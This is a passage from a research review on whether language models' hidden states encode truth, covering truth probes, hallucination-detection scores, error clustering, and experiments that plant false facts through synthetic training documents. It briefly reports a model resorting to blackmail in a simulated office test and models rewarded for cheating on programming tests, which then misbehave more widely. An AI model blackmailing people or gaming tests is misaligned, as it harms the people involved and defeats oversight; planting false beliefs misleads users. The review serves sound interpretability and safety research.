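A hidden signal of truth is most interesting where the model's output is misleading, so Cho and colleagues compared their two-centre rule with the model's own verdict, which is the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC of both for Qwen2-7B. SciQ contains science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains questions that require everyday reasoning.

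| Signal | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Distance to two centres | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the hidden states provide almost no information beyond what one could get by asking the model. TruthfulQA is different because its questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and the model is as likely to affirm these as the truth.

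Another research group reached the same conclusion only after changing its mind. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, worked with five assistant models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50 questions, each with a right answer $A_i^+$ and a set of wrong ones $W_i$, and averaged the step from wrong to right:

$$\bar d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\tilde h(Q_i,A_i^+)-\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w\in W_i}\tilde h(Q_i,w)\Big)$$

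Here $\tilde h$ is the last token's hidden state, scaled to length 1. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose state lay furthest along $\bar d$. Subtracting the states for wrong answers is essential. When they instead subtracted the state for the question alone, the direction mostly captured the effect of adding any text after a question, and choosing answers with it worked worse than using the models' own probabilities.

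On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% to 59%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 29–40% to 72–81%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their output reflects.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, a later version of the work, covers 12 models. The direction does worse than the model's output in all 36 comparisons, with TruthfulQA as the exception. The abstract doesn't explain the reversal, but it probably happened because the researchers changed how they obtained the model's answer. In the early version, they scored each candidate answer by its average log-probability after the question, without showing the model the other options. In the later version, the model chose a letter from a list. If the direction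 still got about 80% of the science questions right with Qwen2.5-7B, the model must have done better than that by choosing letters. Most of the original gain would then have come from using a poor method to obtain the model's answers.

The exception for TruthfulQA matters because it agrees with Cho and colleagues' table and concerns errors that a model endorses. But we have to check what else distinguishes TruthfulQA's right answers from its wrong ones before treating the exception as evidence of hidden truth.

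### Directions that fit one benchmark

A probe that detects truth should work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, where average scores ranged from 0.39 for Mistral-7B to 0.66 for Qwen2-7B. On a fourth benchmark, HaluEval, the same probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, so most of them rated wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 on it, but the direction they learned was almost at right angles to the one learned from TruthfulQA.

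Armstrong and colleagues found similar angles in their early version. For their three smallest models, a direction derived from science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for one derived from TruthfulQA. They propose that models have separate notions of factual correctness and truthfulness. The probes may instead have learned differences between right and wrong answers that are specific to each benchmark.

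GPT-2's scores support the second explanation, at least for HaluEval. In Cho and colleagues' tests, probes on this very small model scored 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA, which is close to guessing, but 0.98 on HaluEval. Probes on Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.99 on HaluEval, and those on Qwen2-7B, which has sixty times as many parameters as GPT-2, also scored 0.98. HaluEval must contain some other clue, because a model's knowledge makes so little difference to the score. This probably also explains why small models scored almost perfectly on HaluEval's questions in Cherukuri and Varshney's work.

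Probes generalize better when they are trained on several benchmarks at once. When Cho and colleagues trained probes this way and tested them on a benchmark they had left out, the five larger models scored 0.73 to 0.91 on average, while the GPT-2 models stayed at 0.50 to 0.56. A quirk of one benchmark's wording could not produce this, so the larger models' hidden states seem to share something across tasks. That may not be truth, because the averages cover SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, where the model's own verdict is already an excellent guide to the correct answer, and Yu, Li and colleagues showed that a probe can learn a model's preference instead. The harder test is to train a probe on ordinary questions and check whether it identifies misconceptions that the model believes.

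### Reading an answer and giving one

Researchers applied all of these probes to supplied answers. This let them hold the question constant, but it has two drawbacks for studying confident error.

The probe may be detecting wording, since people who write plausible falsehoods may favour different lengths, phrases or levels of detail than people who write correct answers. Cho and colleagues checked for the most obvious cues. Length alone scored 0.54, and the probe still scored 0.93 on unseen paraphrases. The probe therefore doesn't rely on exact phrases, but it could still use the denials, hedges or specific dates that paraphrases usually keep. In GPT-2, the internal features most associated with wrong answers included hedging and abstract concepts, while those associated with right answers included names and numbers. Each feature correlated only weakly with correctness, but a probe can combine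 thousands of them.

The other drawback is that the model may never give the supplied answer on its own. Cho and colleagues compared 200 model-generated answers with those in the benchmark and found no exact matches. Results from Gekhman and colleagues also suggest that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A probe on supplied answers measures recognition, whereas a detector in ordinary use can read only the hidden state behind the answer the model generates, such as "Saskatoon".

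Generated answers avoid both problems, but accuracy on them is often much lower. Servedio and colleagues asked Llama 2 and OPT-6.7B each question from a part of TriviaQA ten times. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so that right and wrong answers came from the same questions. The kind of network that had reached 83% on simple sentences reached 55% to 59% on these answers, depending on the model and layer. It was trained on generated answers too, so the change of material between training and test can't fully explain the drop.

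This is the most discouraging result for hidden truth signals, but it covers only uncertain errors, because the data excluded questions that a model got wrong every time. The study also used old models, and GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, so some of the shortfall may be due to labelling errors. Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.85 on generated answers from a newer Mistral model, though it could have relied partly on telling easy questions from hard ones.

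Armstrong and colleagues report a similar failure in the early version of their paper. They had a model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction from science questions to pick one. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's greedy answers and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Both the subject matter and the form of the answers differed from the science questions, so the test can't show which caused the failure.

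### What geometric scores respond to

Some detectors need no labels and assume that the hidden states of a hallucinated answer have an unusual shape, such as spreading over a larger volume. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested this assumption by changing one property of an answer at a time.

They had Llama-3.1-8B read answers such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". In other versions, they altered the number, used the same number to answer a different question, repeated the answer with contradictory numbers, or broke the answer off early. They then computed three scores. The hidden score measures the volume that the tokens' states span, matrix entropy measures how evenly the states spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. The table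 gives the AUROC for the most severe changes, at the best layer for each entry.

| What was wrong with the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, multiplication only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| False number, historical dates only | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| False number, three subjects together | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to another question, together | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
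| Contradictory repetitions, together | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The scores respond strongly to answers that are off the subject or contradict themselves, but only weakly to answers that are merely false. When three subjects are combined (the third was counting words), whether an answer is a sum or a date affects the scores more than whether the number is right. The scores are least able to catch fluent, relevant and consistent falsehoods such as "Saskatoon".

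Yeats and colleagues could correct for the subject by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. If $f$ is the score of the original, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the copies, the corrected score is

$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{s}$$

The correction compares an answer's score with the scores of copies in which the number is changed by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. For example, an answer that scores 3.0 when its copies average 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets $-4$, because it is four standard deviations below their average. This suggests that the answer is right. With this correction, the hidden score and matrix entropy reached 0.96 for the mildest errors in all subjects together. The correction works well when the model favours the true number over its neighbours. If the model favours a false number, the false answer may stand out from its copies in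 the same way, and the experiment did not examine such cases separately.

### How much remains after confidence

Right answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, so a probe can also score well by reading the model's confidence from its hidden states. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the signal on average across 14 models. How much remained depended on a model's architecture and training, which might be one reason studies of different models disagree.

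Other comparisons find that hidden states add little to output signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that, for Qwen and Llama models, adding hidden states to output signals raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where errors depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, hidden states added less than 0.005. Knowing which identifier a question contained was enough to score 0.98 for Qwen on that task, so a probe with a similar score has learned which identifiers in the test set go with errors.

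*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of at most about three percentage points in predicting correctness, which was within the noise, once the prediction already used features of the prompt. It argues that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question, since it makes that decision itself, whereas correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". I have no objection in principle to this premise, but it leaves open whether training produces a representation of correctness anyway.

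Question difficulty is another shortcut for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the models' reasoning, hidden states did little to improve predictions of which questions a model would get right, compared with a baseline that included difficulty. They could still be used to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, which is more encouraging than Servedio and colleagues' result.

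*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the most relevant comparison for confident errors. It keeps only the half of the items on which each model is most confident, then subtracts the AUROC of the model's confidence from that of a probe. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these confident items were wrong, the probe's median advantage was 0.18 with one training method and 0.30 with another. On the other datasets, a probe could add little. Hidden states thus contain information beyond confidence on TruthfulQA, but this comparison does not show whether that information reflects truth or a feature of the benchmark.

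### Two routes to a verdict

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reconciliation in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They trained probes on generated answers from 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and asked where the probes' information came from. To test this, they blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. They called a case question-anchored if the classification changed and answer-anchored if it didn't. In one example, where the model answers "Columbia" when asked for the capital of South Carolina, the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina".

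Sorting cases by whether the probe's prediction changes guarantees some difference between the groups, and a prediction near the probe's threshold changes easily. Better evidence for the distinction comes from a separate test in which the model processed the answer without the question. The probe's predictions shifted substantially for question-anchored cases and hardly moved for answer-anchored ones. Question-anchored answers were also correct more often and tended to concern better-known subjects.

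This could explain much of the conflict. Supplied answers may contain many clues to whether they are correct, so a probe can do well without any information from the question. For generated answers, a probe may instead measure how strongly the question activated a memory. Such a probe would detect a guess about an obscure person, but a false association also activates a memory, which fits the low scores that Cheang and colleagues found. The word "Saskatoon" doesn't indicate whether it is the right answer, and the process that leads from the question to that answer might look much like successful recall.

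Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation on confident errors or match right and wrong answers for confidence. On PopQA, their ordinary probe for Llama-3-8B scored 0.89, only slightly above the 0.85 from the lowest token score in the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the gap was much wider, at 0.82 against 0.61. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Who wrote the answers | Control for confidence | What the labels separated | Transfer |
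|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | The model | No matching, but associated errors were as probable as facts | Facts and one class of error | Tested on the same relations |
| Cho and colleagues | Benchmark | Compared with output signals | The benchmark's right and wrong answers | 0.39–0.66 from one dataset, 0.73–0.91 from several |
| Armstrong and colleagues, early version | Benchmark | Compared with answer probability | The benchmark's right and wrong answers | Good between some exam subjects, weak to misconceptions |
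| Yeats and colleagues | Researchers, from templates | None | True and altered numbers | 0.56–0.60 with subjects together |
| Servedio and colleagues | The model | None, but only questions with mixed answers | Right and wrong answers, judged by GPT-4o mini | 55–59% accuracy on new quiz sites |
| Luo and colleagues | The model | Compared with token scores | The model's right and wrong answers | Scores for each dataset separately |

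### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies combines a model's own answers with matched confidence and a test on new subjects. Such a study could use the same matched pairs as the test for basins, each with a confident wrong answer from the model and an equally probable right one. The subjects in each pair would also need to be equally well known, and every token that determines the name would need a probability of at least 0.95. The probe would be trained on some relations, such as spouses and record labels, and tested on others, such as capitals. Comparing it with a second classifier that uses only the text and the output probabilities would show how much the hidden states add.

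Huang and colleagues collected well over a thousand confident wrong answers from the assistant version of Mistral-7B, which is enough for this test. With 500 pairs, a useless probe's score would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.02, so even a weak signal would be detectable. Huang and colleagues' own probes separated confident errors from confident right answers fairly well, but they did not match the answers for subject or test the probes on new relations.

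If confident errors are ordinary recall of false associations, the score should be close to 0.5 even on familiar relations. A high score on familiar relations and a chance score on new ones would mean that the probe had learned the relations in its training set. If the score stayed high on new relations, the hidden states would contain a general signal that the model does not use in its output, though not necessarily the right answer. One could then rematch the pairs on the probability that the base model gives each answer. If the signal disappeared, it was probably uncertainty left over from before post-training. If it remained, there would be a much better case for saying that it tracks truth.

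## What planted false facts show about coherent mistakes

Nobody knows which training texts led Qwen3-8B to name Saskatoon as a capital, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the answer is. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a falsehood they choose, so that the error has a known cause. The most thorough work of this kind, *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in the assistant version of Llama-3.3-70B. It then tested whether the model's other answers agreed with the planted fact, as they would if the model had learned it in pretraining.

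### Planting a fact about cakes

One of the 24 facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which this is true, including reasons for the practice and some of its consequences. A language model listed kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles. It then generated ideas for specific documents, wrote them and revised each one. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80.

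The researchers mixed these synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text of both. Each synthetic document began with a short tag that the model saw but was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. None of the training text looked like a chat, so when the model later recommended 450°F to a user, it was applying what it had learned in a new setting. The model usually began to adopt planted facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

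The 24 facts differ in how plausible they are:

| Type of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | A December 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed |

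The researchers put the cake fact in the first group.

### Using the fact and defending it

To test whether the planted fact generalized, the researchers set tasks that depended on the baking temperature without asking for it. For example, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test whether the model would stick to the planted fact when challenged, they told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the planted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

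The researchers compared training on synthetic documents with two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt asserting the false fact, the best of 20 written by Claude. The other was direct editing, which finds where the network stores the link between a subject and an attribute and overwrites it. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks about as readily as models trained on documents, but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents mostly kept to it, except for some of the facts that contradict basic knowledge. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of the fact but not the others.

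The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct editing, which suits single links such as "the capital of France is Rome". The researchers had to break each story into separate sentences, and the model could not connect them. This failure is still relevant to natural errors, because if Qwen3-8B has one faulty link between Saskatchewan and Saskatoon, its error may resemble an edited fact more than a planted one, with a wrong answer to the direct question and correct answers to related questions.

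More reasoning did not help the models recover. The researchers planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still gave 450°F.

Even when researchers successfully planted a false fact, the model's answers could depend on how they asked about it. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

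Planting a false fact also worked better when the model already found it likely. Before any planting, the researchers gave the model a choice between the true and false versions of each fact and recorded the probability it gave the false one. This probability explained close to 60% of the variation in success across the 24 facts on most tests. The errors that ordinary training produces may also take hold most easily when the model already finds them likely.

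### Telling planted falsehoods from knowledge

The researchers then looked for signs of disbelief in the hidden states. A standard truth probe, trained on 200 true and false statements about other subjects, mostly classified the planted version as true and the real fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which abandoned the claim when challenged. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence of belief. This result would be expected if such probes partly detect which answer a model currently favours.

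In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama-3.1-8B and also tested 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a linear probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Since half of the planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising material from synthetic documents.

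The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left out the planted true facts, the probe could also use traces of synthetic training. It then detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, but still mostly missed two of the five.

The result is less surprising for the later events. The model had no information about what really happened, so planting filled a gap, and because the researchers had picked surprising events, the false version often looked more likely from the start. Only the three earlier events suggest that a falsehood can compete with contrary knowledge and leave no linear trace, and three facts in one 8-billion-parameter model are a small basis for a general claim. A non-linear probe, or one trained on more subjects, might also have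 detected these falsehoods.

A probe's ability to detect a planted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it either. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into recognisable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to things being normal or expected. The synthetic documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have been responding to their tone.

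### False facts supplied in the prompt

Planting a false fact through training requires writing new documents and training the model again for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it had learned. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it supported. They then put an unfamiliar false fact in the marked part and measured the belief rate, which is the share of responses in which the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from.

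On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts therefore added about 0.1 on average.

To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer $l$ it fits a matrix $J_l$ that approximates how the hidden state there affects the final one, and applies this matrix before reading off tokens:

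$$p^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(J_l\,h^{(l)})\big)$$

Just after the original model had read a false fact, its top ten tokens included an average of 0.53 words such as "false" or "mistaken". In the trained model the average was 0.01, the same as for true facts. Part of this drop is a general effect of the training, because the count for false statements elsewhere in the prompt also fell, from 1.7 to about 0.3. The count also did not predict which false facts the trained model later defended.

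The method fell short in several ways. After two rebuttals, the trained model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, far more often than the original model (0.6%) but less often than models trained on documents about a single fact. On practical tasks, it often named the prompt as its source. It did worst on events after its training data ended, which are the facts that synthetic documents plant most easily. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model had learned nothing else about these events and so attributed the claim to the prompt.

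A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the false facts, but at most 20% of the time it did so without citing the prompt. In a simulated office where this model could blackmail an executive, a planted statement that the situation was real did not clearly change how often it resorted to blackmail. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the smaller model's belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught the model to stop naming the prompt as its source.

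### What would count as a belief

Planting a false fact doesn't settle what it means for a language model to believe something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check a planted belief with essentially the same methods as any other belief. In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for any feature of the hidden states that is supposed to record which statements the model treats as true. No single standard is enough. The last column applies each standard to the Saskatoon error.

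| Standard | What it requires | In the case of Saskatoon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The feature is right about most things the model should know | It marks most other capitals correctly |
| Coherence | Its verdicts on related statements are compatible | It marks "Regina is the capital" as false |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | It also separates true from false statements about chemistry |
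| Use | The model's outputs depend on it | Changing it changes what the model answers about the province's government |

A feature can be accurate overall and still encode a false belief, for example if it is right about most capitals and wrong about one. There is fairly good evidence that the planted facts are represented coherently, because the standard probe switched to classifying the planted fact as true and the real one as false. There is weaker evidence that the models use the feature the probes detected. The models applied the planted facts in many tasks, but the probes only read the hidden states, so they cannot show that this feature was responsible.

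A planted belief may also leave older associations in place. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on programming tests as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in the tests. The model's answers supported this view across a broad set of questions, even when challenged. They then rewarded the model for cheating. Models trained this way often start to misbehave in other ways, presumably because pretraining text links cheating with bad conduct. The models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour across training runs, while models without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. If the planted view had replaced the older link, the misbehaviour should not have spread.

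Planting a new association worked better. After training on documents that linked cheating with a particular style of moral reasoning, the model adopted that style once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny studied an attitude in one model, so the result may not carry over to simple facts. But their study shows that a model can pass many different belief tests while an older, conflicting association still shapes what it learns next. A model that defended Saskatoon as the provincial capital in conversation could likewise retain strong links between Regina and the provincial government.

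### Whether natural errors hold together

Researchers have tested spontaneous errors much less thoroughly, and mostly by changing the prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 16 open models of up to 30 billion parameters, the newest from the Llama 3 family. They treated an answer as independent of the prompt if two randomly chosen prompts led to the same choice at least 80% of the time. A model that chooses one answer under 90% of prompts and another under the remaining 10% just passes, because two random prompts then agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$.

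Most errors on TruthfulQA passed this test. In the largest model of each family, only 17% to 23% of all answers changed under any of the prompts. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, 31% to 61% changed. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA reflects widespread misconceptions, while on medical questions the models may often be guessing. But the test was easy to pass on TruthfulQA, because there the researchers only reordered the worked examples and left the question unchanged.

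In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in 30 ways, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that vary arbitrarily, which is nearly the opposite.) For the typical semantic illusion, a Gemma model answered 17% of the rewordings correctly and a Llama model 13%.

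Neither "confabulation" nor "semantic illusion" identifies a coherent mistake. An error counts as a confabulation even if the model gives a different wrong answer each time, and one lucky guess is enough to make it a semantic illusion. If each of 30 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 79% of pure guesses would count as semantic illusions.

A harder test is whether a false claim agrees with the model's other answers, and early evidence suggested that it often does not. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues studied cases in which ChatGPT or GPT-4 answered a question wrongly and then supported the answer with another false claim, such as an impossible factorisation of a prime number. When asked about the supporting claim separately, ChatGPT identified it as false in 67% of cases and GPT-4 in 87%. The models had produced these claims to fit an answer they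 had already given.

Many of the errors that Hu and colleagues found in newer leading models, including GPT-5.2, also conflicted with the models' own correct answers about the deciding fact. But these studies did not select errors by confidence, so they don't show how much better, if at all, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 would carry over to related questions.

A scoring scheme in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) would suit such a test. After a model makes a false claim, the researcher asks a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim. A judge then labels the reply as consistent with the claim, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent.

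Answers to reversed questions need more careful interpretation. A model contradicts itself if it names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan but answers "Saskatchewan" when asked which province has Regina as its capital. Failing to answer the reversed question shows little, because models trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other, as Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023. A fair test would measure whether confident errors carry over to other questions less often than equally confident correct answers do.

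### Why natural errors may be less coherent

Experiments with planted falsehoods show that a model can hold a false claim almost as consistently as a fact. They don't establish how often this happens naturally, and several of their details suggest that natural errors are often less coherent.

*Believe It or Not* also tested less varied documents, keeping the number at 40,000 but generating them from fewer distinct prompts. The model still gave the planted answer to direct questions about as often, but it used the fact much less in related tasks. Repetition seems to be enough to produce a wrong answer to a direct question, while broader use requires text that applies the falsehood in many settings. Popular misconceptions may well appear in such text. Thousands of varied documents are unlikely to treat Saskatoon as Saskatchewan's capital, so that error is probably less connected to the model's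 other answers than the planted cake temperature was.

Training on these documents can also make a model more likely to accept false claims in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on documents about one false fact, whether things with invented names, such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The copies gave "real" an average probability of 34%, compared with 1% for the original model. This general tendency could account for some of the apparent strength of a planted belief, and ordinary confident errors need not involve it.

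Something like planting happens by accident in post-training. Atmakuru and Goyal found that reinforcement learning strengthened models' recall of false statements from their own reasoning, by nearly the same amount whether or not the model had retracted the statement before answering. Similarly, *Believe It or Not* found that labelling its synthetic documents as false weakened only the planted facts that contradicted basic knowledge. But the gains that Atmakuru and Goyal measured were small, and they tested recall with multiple-choice questions about the false statement itself, so it remains unknown whether the models would apply these accidental falsehoods to anything else.

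## How to find groups of confident errors

When asked for a capital, a model named the largest city instead, Saskatoon in one case and Yangon in another. If a model often makes this mistake, these confident errors form a group, and a developer who finds the group can correct or flag all of them together, including errors nobody has seen yet. To establish that the group exists, the developer has to show that answers in some region of hidden-state space are wrong more often than equally confident answers to similar questions. Researchers studying image classifiers worked on this problem first.

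### White dogs and Spanish reviews

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for inputs that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. In one of its experiments, classifiers were trained on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats. Colour alone separated the two, so a classifier could learn to label any white dog a cat.

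To find such errors without checking every picture, the researchers kept the pictures that the classifier labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65 and split them into partitions with similar features and similar confidence. They then looked up true labels one at a time, mostly in partitions that had already produced errors. This search looked up more labels in partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs than in partitions of white cats, which had been in the training data. Across four datasets, the entropy of the errors' distribution over partitions was 32% to 37% lower than when the researchers assigned the same items to partitions at random, so the errors were concentrated in certain partitions. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers had created the errors by removing subgroups from the training data. The results therefore show that the method can find existing groups,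 but not how often confident errors form groups on their own.

Later methods searched the network's hidden states. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, looked for a ball in the last hidden layer where the average loss is high. Each input with hidden state $x_i$ gets a weight

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\;0\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the ball and $\tau$ controls its width. The search adjusts both to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum, usually 2% or 5% of the data. Confident errors count most, because an input whose true label has a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, compared with 0.9 at a probability of 0.4. In a classifier of English product reviews, the search found reviews written in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative. Results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering dataset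 were ambiguous. A search like this always returns the worst region it can find, even if the errors are scattered at random, so its output needs a separate test.

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test cases, each with a known subgroup that the classifier handled badly. The subgroup was rare, had noisy labels or broke a correlation that the classifier relied on. Their method clustered inputs using their features, true labels and predicted labels. They fitted the clusters on one set of data and scored the method on another. The method found the known subgroup in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

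Real errors don't come with a list of known subgroups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) therefore showed groups of pictures to 15 people, who described what each group had in common. The researchers then tested the classifier on other pictures that matched the description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below normal. Descriptions were correct for 73% of groups from Domino and 49% from a second method, PlaneSpot, but also for 35% of random collections of errors.

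The number of pictures in a group that fitted the description did not predict whether the description was correct, probably because these methods select errors. A method can collect the few snowy scenes a classifier gets wrong, which looks like a weakness with snow even if the classifier handles most snowy scenes well. A list of a language model's false answers about capitals could easily mislead in the same way.

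These problems remain in newer work. *HiBug2* (2025), which studies image models, reports that the field still has no standard evaluation. It also reports that separate groups may share a cause, because fixing one often improved others that overlapped with it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms groups from errors alone, which probably helped it recover known subgroups more accurately than competing methods. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) recovered some human-defined groups of errors in detecting toxic comments using 2% to 10% of the group labels.

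### Confidence far from the training data

Confident errors can also occur without forming clusters. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is a linear function plus a constant in each. If we multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where the logit for class $k$ is

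$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

Unless two classes have identical rows $v_k$, the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$ for almost every $x$, and the confidence approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha=2$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because if the logits are divided by 2, an input twice as far out gets the same confidence as before. Changing the architecture can prevent it. Hein and colleagues showed that networks whose units respond less the further an input is from the training examples give all classes nearly equal probability far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding one extra class also prevents this.

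Two inputs far out in different directions can both produce confident errors while being far from each other, so a search for clusters would miss them. But the theorem does not apply directly to language models, because it requires inputs of unlimited size. Hein and colleagues point out that even images do not meet this condition. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and its last normalisation limits the length of the final hidden state, so its logits cannot grow without limit. A question about Saskatchewan is also not far from the training text.

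### From answers to clusters

The search starts with the model's own answers to open questions on many topics. Refusals have to be removed before the analysis. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that refusals in Qwen3-1.7B are fluent text to which the model gives high probability, and that their hidden states form a distinct cluster by layer 28. If a grader marks these refusals as incorrect, they will show up in the analysis as a tight cluster of confident errors, even though none of them is a false answer.

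Multiple-choice questions carry a different risk, which is that a model's preference for one letter can look like knowledge of a topic. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models on the same 500 questions to see which ones they got right or wrong together. After accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letter of the correct option and moved with it when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

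The next step is to keep every answer in which each token that determines the name has a probability of at least 0.95, including right answers for comparison. One then divides the answers into an exploration half and a test half, with all questions about the same person or place in the same half. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that earlier results on its model were inflated because examples built from the same item were in both the training and test data.

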